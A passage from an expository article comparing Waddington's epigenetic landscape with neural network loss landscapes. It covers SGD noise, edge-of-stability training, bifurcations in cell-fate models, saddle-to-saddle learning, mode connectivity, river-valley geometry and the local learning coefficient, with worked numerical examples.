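The two-parameter network, with its examples split between products of 0.5 and 1.5, also has proportional noise, and C is exactly H/4 on the valley floor. If e is the error on one example, a step of SGD changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e². The average loss is constant along the floor, so gradient descent on all the data stops wherever it reaches the floor. But e is never zero there for any single example, so SGD keeps shrinking the imbalance between the weights. With η = 0.1, a run that starts at (2, ½) loses half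 of the imbalance about every 220 to 250 steps and drifts along the floor towards (1, 1), because the quasi-potential slopes that way.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, brought this line of thought to deep learning. They argued that SGD minimises the average of a potential that is generally not the loss, plus a term that favours spread-out weights. They measured gradient noise in image classifiers and found it very uneven, with most directions receiving almost none. They concluded that the most likely paths of SGD resemble closed loops rather than random motion around a point. Their theory treats SGD as continuous noisy motion, an approximation that works best when steps are small. The persistent currents described in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026)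 fit this account.

### Momentum and large steps

With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the state has to include the velocity v of the weights as well as their position. In a valley of curvature h, a continuous version of the motion is

dx = v dt, dv = −(γv + hx) dt + noise,

where γ is friction. If friction is low, the weights overshoot the minimum and swing back, and a plot of v against x is a spiral. Momentum thus gives even a single weight a whirlpool of its own.

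If the noise is uniform, the landscape still describes where the system spends its time, despite this flux. The steady-state density is proportional to exp(−(L + v²/2)/T), so the share of time spent at each position depends only on the loss.

Large steps cause a different failure. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a displacement in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A ball rolling smoothly would settle at such a minimum, but gradient descent cannot. Momentum raises the threshold to 3.8/η at the common setting that carries over 0.9 of each step.

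Gradient descent on the average loss of the two-parameter network can move away from a minimum if the curvature there is too high for the step size. At the minimum (2, ½), the curvature across the valley is 4.25, which exceeds the stability threshold of 3.33 for η = 0.6. A run that starts at (2, 0.51), where the loss is 0.0002 above the valley floor, swings from side to side, and after nine steps its loss is 0.31 above the floor. The swings also shrink a² − b², as the noise did before. The run ends near (1.42, 0.70), where the curvature is about 2.5 and the minimum is stable. It has climbed the loss surface from beside one minimum and come down at another of the same height.

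*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary networks trained on all their data at once often operate at this threshold. The largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. For SGD, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that the curvature of individual batches along their own gradients settles near 2/η, while the curvature of the full loss stays lower.

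Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, recover a smooth path from this behaviour by averaging out the oscillations and deriving an equation for what remains. The averaged path follows the downhill slope of the loss, with a correction that stops the curvature from rising past the threshold. The picture of a rolling ball still fits this path reasonably well, but the landscape under the ball depends on the step size as well as on the data and the network. This may also help explain why networks can change their behaviour rapidly as the step size or batch size varies, a finding mentioned in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*.

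### What Fassoni's model assumes

Fassoni starts from a row of cell states. Cells divide, compete for resources, and switch to neighbouring states at given rates. For two neighbouring states, the sum of the forward and backward switching rates determines the noise D, and the difference between them determines the drift v. Fassoni derives both D and v from the switching rates, but takes the rates themselves as inputs rather than deriving them from a model of genes.

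Fassoni next introduces the epigenetic potential by setting v equal to the downhill slope of a surface V. In one dimension such a surface always exists, so this step adds no information about cells. In two or more dimensions it is a substantial assumption, because it rules out the kind of flux that Xu and colleagues find in the two-gene switch. The model shows what would follow if cells descended a potential, but does not establish whether they do.

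A state can be common because cells move into it or because the cells already there multiply, and a surface computed from P does not distinguish between these causes. Fassoni's more original result is a proof that multiplication eventually stops affecting the proportion of cells in each state if all types of cell share the same brake on growth and the brake depends only on their total number. In one simulation, switching alone would put 68 per cent of the cells in the left-hand of two valleys, while cells in the right-hand valley can multiply up to twenty times as fast. The mixture shifts to the right as the population grows and later returns to 68 per cent on the left. In this landscape, the effect of the growth phase lasts anywhere from one to about 900 time units, depending on the noise, while growth takes about five.

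Without the condition on growth, the population may never settle. In Fassoni's counterexample, three cell types contribute unequally to the brake on growth, and the total population keeps swinging between about 1.5 and 43. An ordinary training run has no equivalent of this population growth, because it follows a single network that does not divide.

Fassoni also lets the noise vary from state to state. The effective surface then has a slope of V′/D, where V′ is the slope of V, so noise makes valleys shallower or deeper but cannot move them. In the earlier example, by contrast, noise turned one resting point into two valleys. The results differ because Fassoni defines the drift so that his equation for a single cell contains an extra push towards noisier states, which exactly cancels the tendency of cells to collect in quieter ones. Whether noise moves a valley therefore depends partly on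 what a modeller counts as noise and what as drift.

He separates two ways for a cell to become more changeable. Higher temperature means stronger random kicks, which flatten the surface. In one simulation, doubling the noise cut the typical time to reach a distant valley from about 250 units to 22. Higher mobility means that a cell responds faster to both the slope and the kicks, which speeds up every transition but does not change the steady state. In SGD, a larger step size raises mobility and temperature together, because it moves the weights further at each step and also widens the region in which they settle.

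## Branch points as bifurcations and as saddles

A branch point in Waddington's drawing can represent either a bifurcation, where the landscape changes, or a fork at a saddle on a fixed landscape. Biologists who fit landscapes to cells mostly have the first in mind, while theorists who study why networks learn in stages mostly work with the second.

### Two kinds of fork on one curve

A curve in one dimension is enough to show both. Let x be the state of a system and let its height be

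V(x) = x⁴/4 − rx²/2 − hx,

where r and h are outside conditions. The ball moves at a speed equal to the downhill slope, so dx/dt = −x³ + rx + h.

When h is zero, the curve is symmetric. While r is negative, it has a single valley at x = 0. As r rises past zero, the valley floor turns into a hilltop, and two valleys move away from it, at x = √r and x = −√r. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, and it is the closest match to the forks Waddington drew.

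With r held at 1, raising h tilts the curve down to the right. The left-hand valley becomes shallower and its floor moves towards the hilltop. The two meet at x = −0.577, when h reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Beyond that tilt the left-hand valley no longer exists, and a ball that was resting in it rolls into the right-hand one. If the curve is then levelled, the left-hand valley returns but the ball stays on the right.

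Paths can fork without a bifurcation. With the curve fixed at r = 1 and h = 0, a ball released at x = 0.01, just beside the hilltop, takes about 4.1 units of time to reach 0.5 and only another 1.3 to reach 0.9. A ball released at −0.01 reaches −0.5 and −0.9 in the same times. In a system with more dimensions, a saddle can take the place of the hilltop.

A slow start followed by a quick change doesn't prove there was a saddle. If the tilt is 0.395, just past the point where the left-hand valley vanishes, a ball that starts at x = −1 still takes more than 20 units of time to pass the place where the valley used to be.

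A slight tilt is also enough to break a pitchfork. Suppose r rises slowly while the curve has a tilt of h = 0.01. The second valley opens at x = −0.17 when r is about 0.088, but the ball is then at x = 0.34. It stays in its original valley and never reaches a fork, because the new valley opens some distance away.

In a cell, a tilt of exactly zero would usually be a coincidence, but in the two-parameter network the tilt is always zero. With a weight-decay penalty of 0.05(a² + b²) and a target product of c, the loss along the line a = b is 2V plus a constant, where x is the shared value of the two weights, r = c − 0.1 and h = 0. No choice of data can tilt this curve, because reversing the signs of both weights changes neither the output nor the penalty.

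### Valleys that vanish

In *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, Ferrell proposes a landscape that starts with many valleys and loses some as cells commit. His argument is partly about whether commitment can be undone. If an inducing signal removes the old valley in a fold, as tilting the quartic does, the cell keeps its new fate after the signal has gone. A pitchfork does not ensure this, because lowering r again merges the two valleys and returns every cell to the middle. Ferrell makes an exception for lateral inhibition, where the two competing cells are alike and so provide the symmetry that a pitchfork needs.

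Ferrell examined models of two processes. Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, classified all the ways a cell with up to three stable states can change as two outside conditions vary. They assume that the cell always comes to rest instead of cycling, and that nothing depends on an exact coincidence, which rules out most pitchforks. Under these assumptions, only folds and flips matter to a cell's choice. In a flip, the route down from a saddle switches from one valley to another, but no valley appears or disappears.

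This leaves two basic ways for an uncommitted cell to reach one of two fates, A or B. In a *binary choice*, the uncommitted state lies between A and B, with a saddle on each side. One signal makes the uncommitted state merge with the saddle on A's side, and all the cells go to A. A different signal makes it merge with the saddle on B's side, and they all go to B. In a *binary flip*, the only exit from the uncommitted state is over one saddle, and the route beyond that saddle leads to either A or B. A signal can switch the route from one fate to the other. Near the switch, a little noise is enough to send some cells to each fate, so the signal sets the proportions in which a population divides.

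Under the same assumptions, there is always a height function that falls along every path. The cell need not take the steepest way down, though, and the ball in the whirlpool does not. In *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022) take one height function with three valleys and let cells cross its contours at two different angles. The route from the same saddle leads to a different valley in each case, so cells on the same surface can end up with different fates.

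The same problem can arise in neural networks. Popular training methods such as Adam rescale the slope separately for each weight, so two runs on one loss surface can leave the same saddle in different directions.

At the exact moment of a flip, the route from the upper saddle leads to the saddle between A and B. A cell could then pass from one saddle to the other, but the slightest change in the signals breaks this connection.

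### A landscape fitted to stem cells

*Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* (Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues, 2022) fits both kinds of decision to data from mouse embryonic stem cells. Over five days in a dish, these cells first become epiblast, an uncommitted tissue of the early embryo. They can then become either anterior neural cells, which belong to the front of the nervous system, or caudal epiblast, which builds the trunk. Caudal epiblast produces posterior neural cells, which form the spinal cord, and mesoderm, which forms tissues such as muscle.

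Two signals, WNT and FGF, steer the cells. The researchers used a drug to switch on WNT signalling for different lengths of time, and supplied, withdrew or blocked FGF. They collected 149 datasets covering 23 of these schedules, and sorted the cells into types by measuring five marker proteins in each cell. They counted a cell as in transition if it had less than a 65 per cent probability of belonging to any one type.

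Without the WNT drug, the epiblast cells all moved to the anterior neural state once FGF was gone. With the drug, they moved toward caudal epiblast, which suggested a binary choice. Caudal epiblast cells instead produced a mixture, with more mesoderm the longer the drug was present, which suggested a binary flip. The researchers joined the two landscapes at the caudal epiblast. Their model has 20 parameters: 18 for how the signals set the landscape's shape and the cells' speed, one for noise, and one for a memory effect, because the effects of long exposure to the drug lasted after the exposure ended.

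They fitted the model by simulating cells under many parameter settings and keeping 10,000 that gave roughly the right proportions of each cell type. They used 343 measured proportions from seven schedules for the fit and held back another 196 from four schedules as a check. The model matched both sets well. In one of the held-back schedules, the drug was present for only 12 hours, and some cells that had begun to become caudal epiblast turned back. The simulated cells did the same, although the data used for the fit included no such reversals.

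The model then failed a harder test. Sáez and colleagues gave cells 12 hours of the drug, followed by one or two cycles of three hours without it and three hours with it. For two cycles, the model predicted that about half the cells would become anterior neural and that almost no caudal epiblast would be left by day 5. In the experiment, few cells became anterior neural and many caudal epiblast cells remained. Refitting the model with these data made the caudal epiblast valley more stable.

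The refitted model did better. On its landscape, no combination of the signals removes the anterior neural valley, so cells already in it should stay there if they receive WNT and FGF signals on day 4, and they did. The model also correctly predicted that blocking FGF after removing the WNT drug, a combination none of the earlier experiments had used, would push more caudal epiblast cells into the posterior neural state.

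These predictions are better evidence than the fit. The researchers chose the two shapes after looking at the data, so a good fit alone doesn't rule out other shapes. The model also leaves out how cells influence one another.

One result blurs the distinction between a changing landscape and a fixed one. While the drug is present, caudal epiblast cells leave that state at a roughly constant rate, as if noise were carrying them one by one over a low saddle. The signal determines the saddle's height and where the route beyond it leads, but the surface doesn't have to change when a particular cell leaves.

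### How general the cell results are

The newest fitted landscape also has flips at its branching decisions. Fontaine, Delás and colleagues built it in *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* (2026) to study cells of the developing spinal cord, using gene activity in about 40,000 mouse cells at ten time points. They found lineages that separate early but later reach the same fate by different routes, whereas Waddington's valleys only divide. Their model predicted the mix of cell types under signal schedules they had not used to build it.

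But it can be hard to tell which kind of decision a cell makes. In the early mouse embryo, cells of the inner cell mass become either epiblast or primitive endoderm, which helps form the yolk sac. Rand and colleagues cite a model in which the uncommitted state lies between the two fates, as in a binary choice. *A geometrical model of cell fate specification in the mouse blastocyst* (Raju and Siggia, 2024) concludes that a flip is the most plausible bifurcation for the same decision.

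A stage of development is not necessarily a valley. Vittadello and colleagues warn that treating cell types as attractors may neglect nearly stable states and long transitions between states. A cell that lingers near a saddle could look like a stable cell type for a while.

Biological landscapes can also have branch points without changing shape. Rand and colleagues discuss a model of how a fly spaces out its bristles, in which each cell discourages its neighbours from forming one. For a ring of eight identical cells, the point where all are equally active is a saddle, with five independent directions leading away from it. Which cells form bristles depends on small initial differences and noise, while the surface for the ring as a whole stays fixed.

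### Learning one mode at a time

The standard example of a neural network moving between saddles is a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, what the network can learn depends only on the correlations between inputs and correct outputs. These correlations can be broken down into *modes*, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly the two patterns vary together. If the task is to list the properties of living things, the mode that separates animals from plants affects many properties and is stronger than the mode that separates birds from fish.

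If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes do not interact, and each behaves like its own copy of the two-parameter network with s as the target. Call the two weights u and v, so that their product a = uv is the amount of the mode learned so far. The loss for this mode is ½(s − a)². With very small steps, gradient descent gives

T du/dt = v(s − a), T dv/dt = u(s − a),

where T is a time scale set by the step size. By the product rule, T da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, so u² + v² = 2a and

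T da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor a keeps learning slow at first, and the factor s − a brings it to a stop when the mode is complete. Solving the equation shows that a mode that starts at a₀ reaches half its final height at

t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

The table gives this time for three modes and three starting values.

| Strength of mode | Start of 0.000001 | Start of 0.001 | Start of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
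| 4 | 1.90 T | 1.04 T | 0.24 T |
| 2 | 3.63 T | 1.90 T | 0.27 T |
| 1 | 6.91 T | 3.45 T | already there |

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full height takes 2.2T/s, whatever the starting value. Starting from 0.001, each mode finishes rising at about the time the next begins. Starting from 0.000001, the rises are just as quick but the waits between them are longer, so the loss falls in clear steps from 10.5 to 2.5, then 0.5, then zero. Starting from 0.5, there are no steps because all three modes grow at once.

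With three modes, the network can come to rest with any subset of them fully learned, which gives eight possible functions, including the one with nothing learned. The function with all three modes corresponds to a minimum, and the other seven correspond to saddles. A run from small weights passes near three of these saddles, first with nothing learned, then with the mode of strength 4 learned, and then with the modes of strengths 4 and 2 learned. The surface and its saddles stay the same throughout.

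This analysis goes back to Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli's *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2014), and they developed it further in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). Linear networks have little practical use, because extra layers don't let them compute anything that a single matrix could not. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare them to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which is simple enough to solve and helps build intuition for harder cases.

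### From linear networks to attention heads

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) look for a common reason why many kinds of network learn this way. They describe a layer as a collection of units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in an image network, or an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text.

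Suppose a network with one unit has stopped learning because one unit can do no better. If a second unit is added with all its weights at zero, then for most of the unit types studied, the output does not change and the slope is still zero in every direction, so the larger network is at rest too. Large networks therefore contain the resting points of smaller ones. But the larger network now has room to improve, and the resting point is usually a saddle.

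Routes also connect these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. A unit with zero weights also stays at zero. While either condition holds, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. A run that leaves a saddle by bringing just one more unit into use stays close to one of these routes until it reaches the next saddle.

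Zhang and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in which swapping two units leaves the network's function unchanged. The symmetry also helps explain why routes between saddles are common in networks and rare in landscapes of single cells. Sáez, Briscoe and Rand point out that models of several identical cells are an exception to their general rules, because the path from one saddle can lead into another. If the cells are only nearly identical, the path passes close to the next saddle without hitting it, as a real training run does.

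In linear networks, a training run brings in one unit at a time because stronger modes in the data grow faster. In networks where each unit's response depends on the square of its incoming weights, the units come in one at a time because of chance differences in their starting values. The equation dv/dt = v² is a simple example of the second case. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger reaches 1 after 499 units of time, when the smaller has only doubled to 0.002. Under dv/dt = v, the smaller would be at 0.5 by the time the larger reached 1.

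The two explanations lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three modes. Adding units hardly changed the learning curve of a linear network. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, adding units shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more units. Making the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

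Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, extend parts of this picture to deep networks whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. They prove that along the best escape route from the saddle at zero, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other. They suggest, but do not prove, that more saddles follow.

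Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, prove for SGD itself that a two-layer network learns the relevant inputs in stages, assuming random Gaussian inputs and some technical restrictions on the training. The inputs it has already learned can make the next one easier to learn. The network can therefore learn the relevant inputs one by one for the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but not for x₁x₂x₃ alone. With d inputs in total, the conjectured training time grows roughly as d² for the first function and d³ for the second.

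### Where the stages disappear

Zhang and colleagues describe several cases where saddle-to-saddle learning fails, although some theorists, including Kunin and colleagues (2025), have suggested that it is universal. Large random starting weights almost never lie near a route on which the network behaves like a narrower one, so the loss usually falls smoothly. With intermediate weights, the plateaus are less distinct, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. The starting weights need not be small if they have the right structure. For example, a linear network with large starting weights that express only a few modes skips the first plateau but goes through later ones.

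Whether a network moves from saddle to saddle also depends on its type of unit. A tanh unit has an S-shaped response that is nearly linear for small inputs, so a tanh network starts out much like a linear one. But once the weights grow, it need not keep acting like a smaller network, and it does not generally move from saddle to saddle. Some networks have no stages because one unit is enough for the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output.

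The results on resting points and routes apply to deep networks, including those with ordinary attention. The analysis of how a run moves covers only two-layer networks trained with very small steps, and the only attention it covers is linear, though Zhang and colleagues saw similar stages in simulations of some deeper networks. Which part of a full transformer, with attention, ordinary layers and connections that skip layers, would grow at each stage is still an open question. A plateau in the training of a large language model is therefore weak evidence for a saddle of this kind.

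### Taking a branch and adding a skill

A stem cell that becomes mesoderm loses the neural fates, whereas a linear network that learns the mode of strength 4 keeps it and goes on to learn the others. Runs from different small starting weights may take different amounts of time, but they all end with the same function. There are two ways down from a saddle for each unlearned mode, but both lead to the same function, as in the two-parameter network.

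A shortage of hidden units doesn't create a cell-like choice either. A linear network with a single hidden unit can hold only one of the three modes, but from almost any start it ends with the mode of strength 4. If it has learned only the mode of strength 2, it is at a saddle and can still exchange that mode for the stronger one.

The modes can also form a tree. A network may learn to tell animals from plants before it can tell birds from fish, much as an embryo's cells differentiate into broad types before narrower ones. A cell follows only one path down its tree, but the network learns every branch, so in that respect it resembles the whole embryo.

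The branching memories that Boukacem and colleagues study come closer to a cell's decision than a linear network does.

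## The measured geometry of trained networks

A ball in one of Waddington's lower valleys cannot reach the next valley without climbing a ridge. Researchers can test whether ridges also separate trained networks, because they can compute the loss at weight settings that no training run visits. Most of their results are evidence against separate valleys, at least in wide networks.

### Two valleys or one bowl

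Take the two-parameter network again, with its weights now called u and v and the loss written without the factor of ½:

L = (uv − 1)².

The loss has two valleys in u and v, each a curve of minima, on either side of a saddle. In terms of the product p = uv, the loss is L = (p − 1)², a single bowl with its minimum at p = 1. Both curves correspond to this point, so both valleys give the same function.

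The bowl also has no saddle, and its slope at p = 0 is −2. The map is level at the origin only because small changes to u and v there hardly alter their product. With very small steps, gradient descent on u and v moves p at u² + v² times the speed of a ball on the bowl. At u = v = 0.01, this is 5,000 times slower. The loss curve can therefore plateau even where the loss changes steeply with the network's function.

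Some saddles remain in function space. All seven saddles in the three-mode linear network disappear there, because that network can compute any matrix and the loss is a single bowl over matrices. But a linear network with one hidden unit can compute only some matrices, and among those, the matrix that contains only the mode of strength 2 is still a saddle.

### Changes that leave the function alone

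A symmetry is a change to the weights that does not affect the network's function. Reversing the signs of u and v is one, and so is doubling u while halving v. Larger networks have many more, including the swaps of hidden units that help explain saddle-to-saddle learning. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits, and each order is usually a different point in parameter space.

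A unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones also has a rescaling symmetry, since doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Reordering units produces separate copies of a minimum in parameter space, and rescaling extends each copy into a line of constant loss, like the valley floors of the small network.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe further symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Part of the attention calculation depends on two weight matrices only through their product, just as the small network depends only on uv, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. In many transformers, the signals passed between layers can also be rotated, as long as the weights of every layer are rotated to match.

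### Paths between trained networks

To look for a ridge, researchers train two networks from different random starting weights and compute the loss along the straight line between them. If A and B are the two sets of weights, the loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)].

The part in square brackets allows for any difference in loss between the two ends.

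A barrier on the straight line between two networks does not prove that a ridge separates them, because there may be a path around it. Adding a second hidden unit to the small network creates such a path. The weights u and v become vectors in a plane, the output is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, and the loss is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)². In one example, both vectors equal (1, 0) at the start and (−1, 0) at the end. If they shrink through zero, the loss rises to 1, as it does on the ridge of the small network. It rises only to ¼ if they move together along two straight segments that meet at (0, 1), and it stays at zero if they rotate together through a half circle.

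Two groups found low-loss paths between large networks in 2018. According to *Model Merging* (2026), Garipov and colleagues joined independently trained networks with two straight segments, using training to choose where the segments met. Draxler and colleagues separately found paths along which training and test loss were almost flat.

*Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort, Lee and Wales, 2020) mapped minima and the passes between them. Shallow networks and networks with plenty of data had a funnelled landscape, which is easy to descend. Deep networks with little data had more minima, but their losses were similar and the barriers between them were low. Neither pattern looks much like Waddington's hillside, where high ridges separate the valleys further down.

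Later researchers asked whether symmetries explain the barriers on straight lines. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the straight line between two SGD-trained networks has almost no barrier once their hidden units are in matching order. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the first demonstration worked only in networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual and normalised signals in one particular way. Researchers have since extended the result to other kinds of network.

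An experiment described in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) tested the explanation more directly by fixing some of the weights in each unit so that the units were no longer interchangeable. Loss stayed low along straight lines between these networks without any realignment. This suggests that the reordering symmetry causes much of the barrier between ordinary networks.

Reordering neurons is not enough to remove the loss barriers between trained transformers. Theus and colleagues trained small image classifiers and small GPT-2 language models from different starting weights, then searched for the symmetries that best aligned each pair. The table shows the barriers they measured.

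| Networks | No alignment | Mainly reordering | With rotations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 10 classes | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. The search used the loss near the middle of the line as its guide, which is fair because symmetries cannot change what either network computes. But the search replaces one network with an equivalent copy elsewhere in parameter space, so the result shows that the two solutions fit into one valley once aligned, not that training could get from one original network to the other. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) mentions a stricter version of the idea, in which one network aligns with several others at once.

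Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, combined alignment with a bend in the path. On five text datasets, straight lines between aligned GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters had average barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one bend reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. They also joined a model trained with AdamW, a standard training method, to one trained with Muon, a newer method. The two methods leave recognisably different patterns in the weights, and the pattern changed gradually along the path. The loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the two ends and between 3.52 and 3.55 at the five points reported in between.

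Real ridges can exist in narrow networks. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset for a network with two hidden units on which the solutions favoured by AdamW and by Muon lie in separate zero-loss regions. Any path between them must reach a loss of at least ½. They also proved that, in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, the solutions favoured by a single training method form one connected set. Much as in the example with arrows, the spare units in a wider network provide paths around ridges.

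A level path can join networks that behave differently. Zhang and colleagues tested networks along the path from one trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, using text from a dataset that neither end network had been trained on. The networks in between did better on this text than the two end networks did on average, although their loss on the original data hardly changed. Networks can therefore compute different functions without a ridge between them, whereas Waddington used ridges to explain why cell types stay distinct.

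The low-loss region also depends on the data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined pairs of networks trained to add numbers modulo 97 by paths along which training loss stayed below 0.0015. A network with zero loss on a set of examples also has zero loss on any subset of them, so adding data can break a zero-loss path but cannot create one.

### A river between steep walls

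If a wide network's solutions form one connected region, training depends on how a run moves within it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, as travel along a river at the bottom of a steep gorge. They were trying to explain the odd loss curve that some developers see when they keep the step size large for most of training and cut it quickly near the end. The loss stays high while the steps are large and drops sharply when they shrink, often to a lower value than a gradual reduction would have given.

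A simple river valley reproduces this behaviour. Let x be the distance from the river, y the distance along it, and

L = 50x² − 0.1y.

Suppose the batches add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the slope across the valley. With a step size of 0.01, jitter between the walls raises the average loss by 0.5, while 1,000 steps of progress along the river lower it by 0.1. With a step size of 0.001, jitter raises the loss by only 0.026, but progress lowers it by only 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the first run has a higher loss than the second, 0.40 against 0.02, even though it has travelled ten times as far along the river. If the first run then takes 50 steps of the smaller size, the jitter shrinks and its loss falls to about −0.07, while the second run's is still 0.02.

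Wen and colleagues define a river as a curve on which the slope points in the direction of least curvature. They prove, under several smoothness conditions, that a training run starting near the river approaches it and then follows it at a predictable pace. This is close to Waddington's homeorhesis, because the run returns to its course. The river can also bend. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives the example (y − sin x)² − αx, where the river follows a sine wave and α sets how steeply it falls. But the theory has a single river without forks, and its results for SGD also assume that the river is straight and that noise pushes only across it.

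Wen and colleagues tested for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They saved checkpoints after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training with large steps, and the loss dipped on the straight line between the two. When they instead reduced the step size over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line from the first checkpoint to the new endpoint. Both curves fit the river picture and are good evidence for walls, but they are weak evidence for a river because a plain bowl would produce them too. In a bowl, large steps would leave both checkpoints jittering on the sides with lower ground between them, and the loss would fall along the line from either one to the bottom.

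In experiments summarised in *AMUSE* (2026), the training loss did not fall when researchers kept only the part of each training step along the few steepest directions. It still fell when they kept only the remaining part, along the flatter directions. Most of the movement needed to reduce the loss therefore seems to run along the river on the valley floor.

The valley's shape may come from language itself, because some words are much easier to predict than others. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial language in which a model predicts a person's name from their city. At the best solution, the total curvature that a city contributes is proportional to 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name in that city. If 99 per cent of people in a city are called Ken and the rest share one other name, this value is about 0.02. In a city split evenly between two names it is 0.5,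 about 25 times as high. The valley is therefore steep in the direction associated with the uncertain city and slopes gently along the river in the direction associated with the predictable one. In their experiments, the model learned the predictable names during large steps, and the final small steps improved its estimates for the uncertain ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured how the valley walls change during training. In language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, the largest curvature was high soon after training began and then fell steeply, whereas it rose in the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on all their data at once. Batch size mattered more later in the language model runs, when small batches led to wider valleys and large batches to deeper ones. The valley a run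 ends up in therefore depends on its noise as well as on the loss surface.

### The local learning coefficient

A minimum may be level in a few directions or in millions of them, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is a way to measure this. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the LLC. (At some minima, an extra factor that depends on the logarithm of ε appears as well.)

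For a single weight w with loss w², the settings with loss at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the LLC, λ, is ½. For w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ = ¼. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the low-loss interval shrinks by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second. A bowl that curves quadratically in d directions has λ = d/2, and completely level directions add nothing. In the two-parameter network, every minimum has one curved direction and one level direction, so λ = ½.

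Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses this coefficient to describe Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one setting. The initial probabilities are called the prior. After n examples, the learner multiplies each one by exp(−nL) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

Consider the posterior probability of a region whose lowest loss is L. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above this contribute little. The volume of the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so the region's total is proportional to exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy,

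F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where c is roughly constant. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. With few examples, a region with a higher loss can win if it has a lower LLC. As n grows, nL increases faster than λ log n, and the better fit eventually wins.

### From five sides to six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to rebuild the original six. "Superposition" means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in a plane, and a bias.

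In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon. The hexagon fits better but is less degenerate. It has 18 parameters, and rotating it doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 curved directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 curved directions and an LLC of 7.

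| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| LLC | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant c | 3.62417 | 6.37767 |

Subtracting the pentagon's free energy from the hexagon's gives

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535.

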